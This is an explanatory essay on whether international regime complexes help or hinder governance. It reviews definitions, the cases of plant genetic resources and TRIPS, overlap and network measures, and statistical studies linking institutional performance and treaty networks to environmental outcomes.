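# Do regime complexes help or hinder international governance? The empirical evidence

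## What a regime complex is and why its effects are disputed

A regime complex is a set of international institutions that govern the same subject, overlap in rules or members, and are not all under one authority. Trade, climate change, refugees and public health each have one. Scholars of international relations began studying these clusters in the early 2000s, after governments had spent several decades founding new bodies and seldom closing old ones. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) cites a count of more than 2,400 intergovernmental organisations, including subsidiaries, and puts international agreements in the hundreds of thousands. With so many, some overlap is close to inevitable. Scholars still disagree about whether overlap makes governance work worse, as many of the first writers feared, or better.

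An international regime is the set of principles, rules and decision procedures that states have agreed on for a subject, usually in a treaty. An international organisation is a body with members, a staff and a budget, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Many regimes have an organisation to run them, but some don't. The word "institution" covers both regimes and organisations, and most writers on regime complexes extend it to informal clubs such as the G20 and to private standard-setters.

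A patent on a vaccine can involve three international organizations. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers TRIPS, an agreement that obliges its members to protect intellectual property, and a member that breaks it can face a case under the WTO's dispute procedure. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) runs treaties under which firms apply for patents in many countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) works on getting vaccines to people who need them. A government that wants a cheap copy of the vaccine in an epidemic must deal with all three, and no court or assembly above them can decide which one prevails. Institutional overlap is the degree to which two institutions share both member states and policy tasks. These organizations have nearly the same members but share only some of their tasks.

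### Who owns a seed

The term "regime complex" dates from 2004, when Raustiala and Victor defined it in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They traced the rules on the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes, and found five regimes where earlier scholars would have looked for one. UPOV, a 1961 convention, gave breeders rights over new plant varieties. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) hosted a non-binding Undertaking of 1983. CGIAR, a network of crop research centres, kept gene banks that were open to everyone. TRIPS required states to protect plant varieties by patents or a system of their own. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 recognised each state's control over its wild plants and promised it a share of the profits from them.

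The 1983 Undertaking conflicted with UPOV. Under the Undertaking, all plant genetic material, including commercial varieties, was the common heritage of mankind and free to all, whereas UPOV allowed breeders to charge for their varieties. Eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations to the Undertaking. Much of this conflict arose within governments. Agriculture ministries went to the FAO, environment ministries to the Biodiversity Convention and trade ministries to the WTO, so the same state could sign up to incompatible principles.

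Scholars have since disagreed about whether the definition should include the word "nonhierarchical". Alter and Raustiala keep it and regard the absence of hierarchy as the feature that drives the politics of a complex. Henning and Pratt (2021), in *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, drop the word and define hierarchy as a pattern in which some institutions in a complex defer to the rules or decisions of another. A complex can then have more or less hierarchy. This matters for evidence because nobody can test whether hierarchy makes complexes work better if complexes lack it by definition. Henning and Pratt also exclude member states, ministries and firms, since a complex that included them would cover the entire politics of its subject. They allow one institution to belong to two complexes, as the World Bank does in development finance and climate change.

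### The case that complexity hinders

The pessimists' worry is fragmentation, meaning overlap without coordination, in which institutions duplicate work or set conflicting rules.

Conflicting rules do the most direct damage. Crop gene banks gave open access to their samples, but the 1992 Biodiversity Convention let states control access to their own plants. The banks tried ignoring the new rules. They also tried splitting their collections, with open access to samples from before 1992 and regulated access to later ones. Splitting was expensive and nearly unworkable because a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains. About ten years passed before an FAO treaty put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Some of these conflicts are deliberate. Raustiala and Victor call it "strategic inconsistency" when states write a rule in one forum to contradict a rule in another,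 and they give the 1983 Undertaking as an example.

Forum shopping means choosing the institution expected to give the most favourable decision. Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009) introduces a set of short case studies. In one, on election monitoring, Judith Kelley found that some governments sought out the monitors most likely to be lenient and used differences between reports to defend suspect elections. A rule loses force when a state can break it and still point to a respectable body that approves. It is less clear how often states have such a choice. Christina Davis, who wrote the collection's study of trade, suspects that it is rarer than scholars imagine.

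In regime shifting, governments move rule-making from one institution to another in order to change the rules. The United States did this when it took intellectual property into the trade talks that produced TRIPS. Developing countries had wanted to keep the subject in WIPO, but in the trade talks the United States could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents. Developing countries later used the same tactic. They encouraged the WHO and other bodies to defend public health against strict patent protection, then used those bodies' statements in the WTO to win some room for cheaper medicines, though the core obligations of TRIPS stayed in place. A pessimist would conclude that no bargain is ever final. Whether one thinks the second shift did harm depends heavily on one's view of the first.

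The most familiar complaint about regime complexes is that they duplicate effort. In Kelley's case, rival monitoring groups competing for visibility crowded into capital cities, where the journalists were, and neglected the countryside. Stephanie Hofmann, another of Alter and Meunier's contributors, found that the European Union's defence policy largely copied NATO, when complementary forces would have been more efficient. Overlapping mandates do not prove duplication, however. Alter and Raustiala list the WHO, a joint UN programme, the Gates Foundation and an African Union initiative as bodies with a claim on AIDS policy, but judging whether any of their work is wasted would require examining what each one does.

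Each additional institution also adds expense, because states must attend more meetings and get more legal advice, which rich states can afford. Daniel Drezner argues that complexity therefore undoes the levelling effect of multilateral rules and makes cooperation a contest of power again. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs add that a powerful state with several venues can threaten to leave any one of them. Alter and Raustiala collect the replies that international civil servants gain ways around obstruction by states, that campaign groups learn to use several bodies at once, and that weak states can also move issues between regimes, as they did over medicines. The pessimists are surely right about the cost. It is less certain that poor states would have more say in a single institution, since the same powers would probably have designed it.

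### The case that it helps

The optimists' first argument is that overlapping bodies give states alternatives. If only one body has a mandate and a single member can block it, nothing happens, but if there are several, the other members can act through another one. Kelley's study also supports this side. She suggests that fewer states might have let election monitors in if the UN had become the leading monitor. In *Regime Complexity as an Asset*, Panke and Friedrichs (2023) find that, under certain conditions, overlap helped negotiators of the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers international trade in conventional weapons, to overcome gridlock and move beyond the lowest common denominator.

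Several institutions can also try different solutions, and the failure of one does less harm. TRIPS contains something like a planned experiment. The negotiators could not agree on how to protect plant varieties, so they let each state choose between patents and a system of its own, and scheduled a review of the results after four years. According to Raustiala and Victor, that review had barely begun by the end of 2003. Such experiments are useful only if somebody collects the results, and in a complex without a centre no institution is specifically responsible for doing so.

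Another argument is that institutions can specialise, splitting a large problem among themselves according to their expertise. Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude hold that competition tends to push them into doing so. A narrow mandate can also help an institution act quickly. In 1991 the FAO's commission on plant genetic resources adopted the principle of national sovereignty over plants, in almost the same words as the draft Biodiversity Convention, a year before governments adopted the convention. The commission could change its position quickly because it dealt only with plant genetic resources. But the main states already agreed on national sovereignty. When their interests conflicted later in the decade, the FAO did little until the parties had worked out a deal.

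Finally, smaller groups can act sooner than large ones, because states that want deeper cooperation than the full membership will accept can make a separate agreement. Alter and Meunier add that in technical fields the same few diplomats and experts meet in one body after another, come to trust each other and take risks that strangers would not. They also note that small groups have problems such as groupthink. Early action by some states can also make it harder for all of them to act later. Davis observed that regional trade deals reduced support for WTO talks because they settled the easy issues and left fewer parties with a stake in the rest.

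### Hierarchy and the division of labour

Several of these cases appear on both sides of the dispute, which suggests that the number of institutions may be the wrong thing to argue about. Henning and Pratt propose two other variables, hierarchy and functional differentiation. Functional differentiation, or division of labour, means that the institutions in a complex do different tasks.

They expect hierarchy to reduce conflict between rules, because lesser institutions follow the central one. States then have fewer opportunities for forum shopping, and violations are easier to identify, so more states should change their policies to comply. But hierarchy is also rigid. If the central body deadlocks, states have nowhere else to take the dispute, and those that stay unhappy for long enough will found a rival. Differentiation also reduces forum shopping, since a state cannot replace one institution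 with another that does a different job. But an institution without competitors may drift away from what its members want, and they will have no ready substitute for it.

Put together, the two variables give four types of complex.

| Type of complex | Expected change in state behaviour | What dissatisfied states do | Henning and Pratt's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, different tasks | Strong | Fight it out inside existing bodies | Financial regulation |
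| Hierarchy, similar tasks | Intermediate | Mostly shift regimes | Peacekeeping |
| No hierarchy, different tasks | Intermediate | Mostly found new institutions | Climate change |
| No hierarchy, similar tasks | Weak | Both | Biodiversity |

The predicted behaviour is the same for both middle types, so a study that measured only compliance could not tell them apart. A prediction of "intermediate" behaviour is also hard to disprove unless researchers define "strong" and "weak" in advance.

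Other scholars tie the effect to other factors. Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn (2025), in *The complex effects of regime complexity*, examine why actors turn an overlap into an open conflict and how they then manage it. Schmidtke and Hofmann (2026), in *Governing in complexity*, argue that the effect depends on both architecture and political alignment, the extent to which the most powerful member states want the same things from a complex. Alignment could also explain the results attributed to the first two variables. Alter and Meunier point out that where governments agree, they soon resolve any contradictions between their treaties, and complexity hardly affects cooperation. Agreement among powerful states may therefore produce both a clear hierarchy and good results, while the hierarchy itself has little effect. Henning and Pratt respond that an architecture outlasts the wishes of its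 builders, because rival coalitions shape it, nobody foresees all its effects, and governments sometimes choose arrangements to bind their successors.

### Output, outcome and impact

People who dispute whether a complex "works" often mean different things by the word. Output is the decisions an institution makes, such as treaties, standards and reports. Outcome is the resulting change in behaviour. Impact is the change in the underlying problem, such as fewer infections or cleaner air.

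A regime complex can increase output while worsening outcomes. Suppose one body has a strict rule that most states obey even though it is burdensome, and a second body then issues a lax rule on the same subject. Output has doubled, but the outcome is worse because some states that used to obey the strict rule now follow the lax one and remain, formally, in good standing. If instead the first body had deadlocked and had no rule at all, the same lax rule would improve both output and outcome. Pessimists about regime complexes tend to have the first situation in mind, while optimists tend to think of the second.

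People ultimately care about impact, but it is the hardest to trace to institutions. Henning and Pratt take the rapid loss of species as a sign that states have adjusted their biodiversity policies very little. That inference is risky because species could keep disappearing despite full compliance if the treaties required too little.

### What a study would have to compare

The question is causal, so answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Alter and Meunier asked their contributors to imagine their cases without the overlapping institutions. This is the right exercise, but the answers are only as good as the contributors' judgement. The real alternative to a second institution is more often the first one on its own, blocked or not, than a single all-embracing regime, which is mostly unrealistic. Alter and Raustiala give the UN Convention on the Law of the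 Sea as a near example of such a regime, but even that took long and difficult negotiations and left some fish stocks and territorial claims to other bodies.

A correlation between complexity and failure would be weak evidence that complexity causes failure, because states choose which institutions to create and join. Those choices can produce a misleading correlation, known as a selection effect. Regime complexes are more likely to develop around problems on which governments seriously disagree, and such problems would go badly under any arrangement. The bias could also run the other way, if states make more agreements on subjects where cooperation is easy. A convincing study would therefore compare problems of similar difficulty, or one problem before and after a new institution arrived for reasons unrelated to how well things were going. It would need separate measures of hierarchy, differentiation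 and political alignment. It would also have to record behaviour across the whole complex, because a study of one body could count a state as lost when it had only moved to another body's rules, or as gained when it had only moved from them.

A study would also have to cover a long enough period. In 1995, the crop gene banks faced two incompatible sets of rules with no remedy in sight, but a decade later there was a treaty written to reconcile them.

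## How researchers measure complexity and effectiveness

Testing whether complexity hinders governance requires at least two numbers, one for how complex a set of institutions is and one for how well it works. For a long time, most scholars had neither. They described a single regime complex in detail, usually at one point in time, so readers could only guess how its complexity compared with that of others. Newer measures cover far more institutions but capture much less about each.

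### Overlap between two organisations

Haftel and Lenz (2022) score the overlap between two organisations from the members and the policy tasks they share. They treat both as necessary. The WTO and the Universal Postal Union have nearly the same members but stay out of each other's way, since one deals with trade and the other with mail. Mercosur and ASEAN both promote trade, but one does so in South America and the other in Southeast Asia. The score therefore has to come out at zero when either ingredient is missing, and Haftel and Lenz get this result by multiplying two fractions:

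Membership overlap = shared members ÷ (members of A + members of B − shared members)

Task overlap = shared tasks ÷ (tasks of A + tasks of B − shared tasks)

Overlap score = membership overlap × task overlap

The subtraction stops shared members from counting twice. A score of 1 means that two organisations have identical members and tasks.

In an invented example, the Lake Council has five members and two tasks, fishing and water quality. The Northern Union has nine members and five tasks, including those two. Four states belong to both organisations and ten belong to at least one, so membership overlap is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. The organisations share two of their five different tasks, so task overlap is also 0.4. Multiplying the two gives an overlap score of 0.16, which looks low.

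From the Council's side it looks much higher. Four of the Council's five members also belong to the Union, and the Union covers everything the Council does. Haftel and Lenz have a directed version of the score for such cases, which divides by one organisation's own totals:

Directed overlap of A with B = (shared members ÷ members of A) × (shared tasks ÷ tasks of A)

This gives 4/5 × 2/2 = 0.8 for the Council and 4/9 × 2/5, or about 0.18, for the Union. The Council could lose its purpose if the Union began to work seriously on fishing, but closing the Council would barely affect the Union. Averaging an organisation's directed scores over a group of others gives a rough measure of how exposed it is to the rest of a complex.

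Haftel and Lenz applied these scores to 76 of the more authoritative intergovernmental organisations, using 25 policy areas as the tasks. The average score for a pair doubled from about 0.01 in 1970 to about 0.02 in 2014. These averages are low because about 60 per cent of pairs score zero. Most of the growth came from organisations taking on new tasks. Average task overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.18, while membership overlap stayed at around 0.15.

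Scores differ between task-specific organisations, such as the WTO, which deal with a small number of problems, and general-purpose organisations, such as the European Union, which serve a community of countries across many subjects. Pairs of task-specific organisations have an average score of 0.025, about twice the 0.012 for general-purpose pairs. Their scores are also twice as spread out, because two task-specific organisations tend to overlap either heavily or hardly at all. This is partly arithmetic, since many task-specific organisations are global and so share most of their members, and when each has only two or three tasks, one shared task is a large fraction of the total. General-purpose organisations are mostly regional. Their task overlap rose from 0.26 to 0.46, but they share so few members that the product of task overlap and member overlap stays small.

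The score also depends on which tasks count. The WTO and WIPO, two of the organisations involved in a vaccine patent, share 151 of 185 member states and two of three policy areas, which gives a score of 0.54 for 2014. The Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which both promote human rights and democracy, score 0.64. If only core tasks count, the WTO and WIPO rise to 0.81, because trade is the sole core task of both, and the two European bodies fall to 0.28. With an intermediate weighting, both pairs score 0.61. Haftel and Lenz consider all three versions equally valid and advise researchers to choose the one that suits their question. That advice is reasonable, but it also allows researchers to pick the version that supports the conclusion they prefer.

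A high score shows only that two organisations have the opportunity to clash. The policy areas are broad, so bodies in the same area may do different work. Gehring and Faude believe that the WTO and WIPO have settled into a productive division of labour, yet the pair's overlap score more than doubled between 1995 and 2014. The score therefore cannot distinguish functional differentiation from fragmentation. The data also omit informal bodies and stand-alone treaties. Average overlap among organisations that deal with trade has stayed near 0.015 since 1970, even though the trade system is usually described as increasingly complex. Much of that complexity comes from hundreds of trade agreements that have no organisation attached, which the data do not cover.

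### What a link means in a network

Scores for pairs give little idea of the shape of a whole complex, so researchers draw networks, in which links join points called nodes. What a network can show depends on what its links stand for.

Kim (2013), *The emergent network structure of the multilateral environmental agreement system*, maps a network in which each node is a treaty and each link is a reference in one treaty's text to another. Kim went through 747 environmental agreements concluded between 1857 and 2012 and found 1,001 cross-references. These references serve different purposes. The preamble of the 1992 climate convention recalls two earlier ozone treaties as relevant background, while the North American Free Trade Agreement lists certain environmental treaties that take priority if their obligations conflict with its own. Kim calls the network "symbolic" because a reference records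 what negotiators thought relevant when they wrote the text, and the bodies that run the two treaties may never have dealt with each other.

The network was most scattered in 1975, when it had 252 treaties in 128 separate groups, and the largest group held 14 treaties, or 5.6 per cent. By 2012 one connected group held 421 treaties, 56 per cent of the total, although 152 treaties still had no links. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was the most central, with 66 other treaties citing it. Kim found 20 clusters inside the large group, on subjects such as hazardous waste and plant protection, and likened them to regime complexes.

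Kim concludes that environmental law has "defragmented". Kim uses fragmentation to mean disconnection, while pessimists about regime complexes use it to mean overlap without coordination. Two treaties can cite each other and still set conflicting rules. The North American clause exists because its drafters foresaw conflicts. Some of the new connectedness may also reflect a change in drafting style, since treaties from before the mid-1940s often cited nothing and citations multiplied after 1992. Université Laval's *Citations between MEAs* provides Kim's data and coding rules.

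Carattini, Fankhauser and colleagues (2023), in *What does network analysis teach us about international environmental cooperation?*, made countries the nodes instead. They used 546 environmental agreements that 200 countries signed between 1948 and 2015. Two countries are linked if they have signed more treaties together than chance would produce, because a country that signs everything will share treaties with everybody. Carattini and colleagues set out the procedure in a 2021 preprint. They counted the treaties that each pair had in common, then calculated how many the pair would share if each country signed the same number of treaties as in reality but picked them at random. They kept a link only where the real count was improbably high, after correcting for testing thousands of pairs at once. Links have more weight when the shared treaties have few signatories.

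No pair of countries passed this test before 1971. In the early 1970s the network had 37 countries in 12 mostly regional groups. By the early 1980s it had 157 countries in one group, and by about 2000 nearly every pair of countries was linked. The most central countries were European, first the United Kingdom and later France and Germany. Hugh Ward's statistical work on environmental agreements also uses a measure of countries' centrality.

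Nearly every pair of countries can share more treaties than chance predicts, probably because the random comparison preserves how many treaties each country signs but ignores how popular each treaty is. Suppose two countries have each signed 60 of the 546 treaties. If they had picked at random, they would share about six or seven. In practice, both will have joined most of the near-universal treaties, such as those on ozone, climate and biodiversity, so they could easily share thirty without having any particular relationship. A link may therefore mean little more than that both countries take part in global treaty-making.

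The starting date of 1971 is also somewhat uncertain, because the test cannot find links until there are enough treaties to compare. Carattini and colleagues point this out for their single-subject networks, such as the one for air and atmosphere, which becomes significant only in 2000, long after the ozone treaties of the 1980s. The same presumably holds for the network as a whole. The sample also excludes 1,411 of the 1,998 treaties in the source database because important dates were missing.

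Changing the categories altered one of their findings. In the preprint, removing treaties sponsored by the United Nations barely reduced the average number of partners per country. The published version puts UN agencies, such as the FAO, in a separate category. In that version, removing the UN treaties reduces the average notably, especially when the agencies' treaties are removed too.

Neither network is enough to show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. Carattini and colleagues argue that a dense network helps countries coordinate and learn from one another, but they add that it does not measure how ambitious the treaties are. Kim interprets the growth of tightly knit neighbourhoods of treaties as a rise in both cohesion and redundancy, so optimists and pessimists could each cite the same number as support.

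### Whether many institutions make a complex system

All these measures count members, tasks, citations or signatures. In *What makes a "regime complex" complex?* (2020), Hollway argues that such counts do not establish complexity. A thousand institutions that worked independently would be no harder to understand than one, because a researcher could study them separately. Having more of them would even help, by providing more cases to learn from. In Hollway's view, complexity requires large numbers, diversity, overlap and interaction, but the sufficient condition is dependence, meaning that a change in one part affects the others.

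Hollway uses a wristwatch to illustrate the difference between links and dependence. The watch is linked to its band but would keep time without it. A magnet has no link to the watch, yet it can make the watch run fast or stop. Similarly, two institutions may send observers to each other's meetings out of habit and never change anything as a result, while two others with no formal tie may adjust to everything the other does. A citation network would pick up the first kind of relationship but could easily miss the second.

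Dependence can also involve more than two institutions. A new treaty on the high seas changes how existing fisheries and biodiversity bodies deal with each other, and a study that looked at those bodies two at a time would miss that effect. Dependence can also extend through time, when a past event permanently closes off some options. The League of Nations, for instance, might never have recovered from its failures however long it had lasted.

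Ordinary statistics work poorly when institutions influence one another. A simple random sample leaves out many of the institutions that influence those sampled, and a finding from one complex may not apply to another with different dependencies. Averaging the overlap scores of many pairs, as Haftel and Lenz do for whole policy areas, has a similar weakness. Hollway recommends collecting data on entire complexes and using network models that estimate the dependencies.

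Hollway's argument is convincing as a point about definitions, but it is hard to apply. Citations are easy to count, whereas showing dependence requires evidence that an institution would have acted differently if another had not existed. That is nearly as difficult as showing that the complex helped or hindered governance.

### Ratings, compliance and physical change

Effectiveness is no easier to measure. One approach uses ratings of international organisations by the governments that fund them. Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, collected ratings of 53 organisations from reviews by Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. The British and Australian reviews each cover 41 organisations and score them on six points, including how well they deliver results, how well they manage money and how open they are about their finances. Lall combined the scores within each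 review into a single index, using the weighted sum that varied most across organisations, except for Denmark's review, which gave only one overall score.

The average correlation between one government's ratings and another's is 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Lall takes this as a high degree of consensus and as evidence against national bias. It is more like moderate agreement, since at 0.49 one set of ratings accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another. The five governments also did not work independently, because they all drew on the same surveys by the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network. Lall also compares the ratings with those surveys to see whether they match opinion in developing countries, and finds an average correlation of 0.44. Some correlation was to be expected, because the ratings were partly based on the surveys.

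Lall set out to explain why some organisations perform better than others. The World Food Programme and the FAO both work on food security, have almost every state as a member, and employ about 4,000 staff each. Yet in the combined British and Australian ratings of fifty organisations, the World Food Programme has the eighth-highest score and the FAO the fifth-lowest. Lall argues that governments use organisations for narrow national ends, so organisations perform better when they have some independence. In five of six regressions, organisations with more independence in practice had higher ratings. Formal independence made no detectable difference.

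The main drawback of these ratings for studying regime complexes is that each covers a single organisation. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture body, received a low rating. According to Lall, it failed to get results on the ground, and core parts of its education and research work moved to other organisations. But if those organisations do the work well, the complex as a whole may be no less effective.

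Compliance comes closer to outcome, since it concerns whether states do what they promised. But because states write the promises themselves, they can agree on targets they would have met anyway and comply perfectly without changing their behaviour. To address this, some researchers have experts code how much difference each regime made. Others try to estimate the difference directly from physical data.

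Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, did this for two treaties on air pollution that crosses borders in Europe. They compared the actual policy with two estimates: what would have happened without the treaty, and what would have been best for all the countries together. The score is the improvement achieved as a share of the improvement possible:

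Effectiveness = (actual result − result without the regime) ÷ (best result − result without the regime)

Both treaties had a positive effect but fell well short of the best result. As Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal explain in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Helm and Sprinz defined the best result as the one with the lowest total cost. They calculated it from the cost of cutting emissions and an indirect estimate of the cost of the damage.

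A treaty's effectiveness score depends heavily on the estimates used to calculate it. Suppose emissions are 70 with a treaty, would have been 100 without it, and would ideally be 40. The treaty has achieved 30 of a possible 60 units of reduction, so it scores 0.5. If another researcher thinks emissions would have been only 80 without it, the treaty has achieved 10 of a possible 40, and the score drops to 0.25 even though actual emissions are the same.

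The relevant comparison for a regime complex is usually with a single institution, and it is probably even harder to estimate what that institution would have achieved alone.

### Performance and fine-particle pollution

Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (2026), joined the ratings to physical data. The study asks whether air quality improves in the countries where environmental organisations run projects when those organisations perform better. Six organisations in Lall's collection, which Lall had since updated, work on the environment:

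- the United Nations Environment Programme
- the Global Environment Facility
- the Climate Investment Funds
- the Adaptation Fund
- the Least Developed Countries Fund
- the Multilateral Fund for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer

Böhmelt matched each of them with the countries it works in, most of which are poor, for the years 2008 to 2018. The outcome variable was the average yearly concentration of PM2.5, particles under 2.5 micrometres across that are especially harmful to health. The figures combine satellite data with models of atmospheric chemistry and are less reliable where there are few monitors on the ground, as in much of Africa.

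The main models compare each country with itself in other years and remove changes common to all countries. In four estimates, a one-point rise in an organisation's performance score went with a fall in PM2.5 of 0.19 to 0.23 micrograms per cubic metre. When Böhmelt averaged the scores of all the organisations active in a country, a one-point rise went with a fall of 0.69 or 0.90, depending on the other variables in the model. All six estimates are statistically significant, but the effect is small, as Böhmelt acknowledges. PM2.5 in the sample ranges from 3.5 to 83.1, and going from the worst performance to the best lowers the predicted level from about 26.3 to almost 25.5, or roughly 3 per cent.

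Another model separates changes within countries from differences between them. The within-country estimate is again a fall of 0.90. The between-country estimate is a fall of 0.65, but its standard error is almost 23, so it is too imprecise to be informative. A model of timing estimates a fall of 0.61 in the short term and 0.92 in the long term. Böhmelt then replaced the performance measure with the likely causes of performance. Cleaner air was associated with organisations that had more money and more independence in practice, while independence on paper had a smaller effect.

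Böhmelt describes the estimates as likely causal but concedes that none of the methods can fully establish this. Further checks, including a placebo test and models of how countries select themselves into organisations, support the main result. However, each organisation has one score per year, shared by every country it works in, so the 2,137 observations in the largest model rest on at most 66 separate scores. The standard errors account for repeated observations of the same country but not for these shared scores. It is also hard to see how some of the organisations would affect PM2.5. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays to replace ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Adaptation Fund helps countries cope with a changing climate. If particle pollution falls when such bodies perform better, something else may be causing both.

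The study tests performance, not complexity. Its models include no measure of overlap, hierarchy or division of labour, so a country with five good organisations that duplicate one another's work would get the same average score as a country with one good organisation.

### How the measure can decide the answer

In a hypothetical sea, some ships dump oily waste to avoid paying for disposal in port. One organisation regulates them. The coastal states then create two more, and each of the three requires its own reports. Ministries move staff from ship inspections to writing reports, so more captains risk dumping. Meanwhile, a recession cuts traffic from 1,000 ships a year to 700.

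| What a researcher measures | One organisation | Three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Output: decisions per year | 4 | 12 |
| Compliance: reports that states file on time | 100% | 100% |
| Outcome: ships that dump waste | 40% | 50% |
| Impact: oil slicks per year | 200 | 175 |

Researchers would judge the new organisations a success if they counted decisions, and would find no problem if they checked the reports. The harm is visible only in the ships' behaviour. The sea became cleaner because of the recession. At the old rate of dumping, 700 ships would have left 140 slicks.

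## Statistical studies of environmental agreements

A good test of whether complexity hurts the environment would compare a measure of institutional overlap with a physical result, such as sulphur emissions or the size of a fish stock. Researchers have often estimated the effects of single treaties, and Böhmelt's work on air quality covers the performance of organisations, but very few studies regress emissions, fish stocks or compliance on overlap. One difficulty is that overlap is measured between pairs of institutions while pollution is measured by country, so a researcher has to decide which institutions matter to each country, and by how much. The studies that come closest to this test replace either overlap or the physical result with something easier to count.

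### Countries at the centre of the network

Ward (2006) argued in *International Linkages and Environmental Sustainability* that researchers had studied regimes one at a time when their combined effect mattered more. Environmental regimes often share legal principles and institutional designs, and governments, campaign groups and agencies try to coordinate across them. Ward calls the result social capital, roughly the trust and mutual obligation that build up among parties who keep dealing with each other, and which they can draw on when a new issue comes up.

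Regimes also affect each other through nature. For example, some of the chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants are strong greenhouse gases. Because of such side effects, measuring a single pollutant would be a poor test of the whole system, so Ward used four broad indicators of a country's sustainability. Broad indicators combine many kinds of damage. The ecological footprint, for instance, converts what a population consumes into the area of land needed to supply it.

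Ward predicted that countries nearer the centre of the regime network would score better. Other states can more easily put pressure on a central country to cooperate, and a central country is more likely to hear about a regime's harmful side effects.

Carattini and colleagues use three measures of centrality for their network of countries. Strength adds up the weights of a country's links. Closeness measures how few steps separate it from all the others. Betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, so a state that belongs to both a Baltic and a Mediterranean agreement could score highly with few links in total.

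Ward found that centrality had a positive effect on all four indicators. A country's position in the general international system had an additional positive effect, which Ward took as a sign that social capital from wider diplomatic networks carries over to the environmental network.

However, greener states may simply join more agreements. Carattini and colleagues regressed the speed at which countries joined new treaties on how many they had already joined, controlling for fixed characteristics of each country, year and treaty. Countries with more past memberships joined faster, and central countries were also more willing to ratify. Carattini and colleagues treat the regression only as suggestive, and it could support either side. If membership makes governments keener, that is close to Ward's mechanism. But a government that turns green for domestic reasons will sign more treaties and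 cut pollution at about the same time, so its new centrality could correlate with cleaner air without causing it. Böhmelt and Vollenweider (2015), in *Information flows and social capital through linkages*, apply the network argument within one regime, the convention on long-range air pollution. Comparing its members with each other removes the difference between joiners and outsiders, though members can still differ in enthusiasm.

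Wealth could also distort the correlation, in a direction that depends on the indicator. Rich countries can afford both sewage plants and large diplomatic services, which would exaggerate the benefit of centrality for water quality. They also consume more, which would hide some of the benefit in a measure like the ecological footprint. The additional effect of a country's general international position makes such explanations harder to dismiss, because rich and well-run states tend to be central in most networks.

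A change in centrality that a country did not choose would make a better test. The collapse of the Soviet Union may have produced such changes, but their effect on pollution would be hard to isolate. In the network that Carattini and colleagues built, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan appeared as a separate group in 1991 and had joined the main network a year later. Much of the region's heavy industry shut down in the same period, so pollution would probably have fallen whatever treaties these countries signed.

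Even a perfect estimate of the effect of centrality would not show whether regime complexes help or hinder governance, because centrality measures a country's position relative to other countries, not the total overlap among regimes. If governments duplicated every environmental treaty, with the same members and a new secretariat, overlap would rise enormously and ministries would have twice as many meetings to attend, but each country's relative centrality would not change. Ward's result does count against the extreme view that belonging to many connected regimes mostly exhausts governments. If that were true, the most central countries should do worse than the rest, unless their other advantages hid the damage.

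### How legal form spreads between treaties

Böhmelt and Spilker (2016), in *The interaction of international institutions from a social network perspective*, studied treaties instead of countries to see whether environmental agreements with more connections between them become more similar in legal form (hard or soft law). In this literature, hard law means precise and binding obligations, usually with an outside body to interpret or enforce them. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects.

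Their data pair agreements from 1952 to 2000, with one treaty in each pair as the possible source of a design and the other as the possible recipient. Two treaties are linked if some countries have ratified both. To include indirect links, Böhmelt and Spilker used a measure called maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe and calculates how much information could flow from one treaty to the other by all routes combined. In a hypothetical example, treaties A and B have ten members in common, A and C have thirty, and C and B have twenty. Ten units can flow directly from A to B, and another twenty can flow through C, limited by the narrower pipe between C and B. The maximum flow is therefore thirty, three times the direct flow.

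Soft law spread between well-connected treaties, through both direct and indirect links, but hard law did not. Böhmelt and Spilker argue that this is because binding law limits sovereignty more. A government that learns of a useful non-binding provision can copy it at little risk, but it will be much more cautious about accepting another binding one, even if the wording is familiar.

The contrast would be hard to explain if treaties with the same members looked alike only because the same governments wanted the same things, since governments that favored binding law should have produced similar hard provisions too. The result also held when Böhmelt and Spilker dropped pairs of treaties founded in the same year, where it is hard to say which influenced which. However, the data record each legal feature only as present or absent, because Thomas Bernauer and colleagues, who did the original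 coding, found too few treaties in the finer categories. Bernauer and colleagues also left out treaties that were not open to every country, which excludes many regional agreements and much of the overlap between regional and global rules.

Böhmelt and Spilker's finding concerns legal design, which is a feature of output, so it does not measure outcome or impact. Agreements with similar legal forms can also conflict in content, as when two non-binding texts recommend opposite policies. Weak provisions may come to fill a crowded field because they are the ones that get copied, but they could also often be the first versions of stronger ones. Settling this would require tracking the copied provisions and what governments did with them.

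### Losing the United States

Stability and effectiveness are separate results. An arrangement can be hard to destroy yet achieve little, or it can achieve a great deal until its main sponsor leaves.

In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars worried that international institutions depended on a dominant state, or hegemon, and would weaken as its power declined. Recent American disengagement has revived this worry. Morin and Kim (2025), in *Too Complex to Fail*, accept that it seems justified in many areas but regard the environment as an exception. They argue that the environmental complex is less centralised than other parts of global governance, and that its complexity helps it absorb shocks such as the withdrawal of American leadership. Some reformers had long wanted to centralise the system under a World Environment Organization, and Morin and Kim suggest it may be lucky that this never happened.

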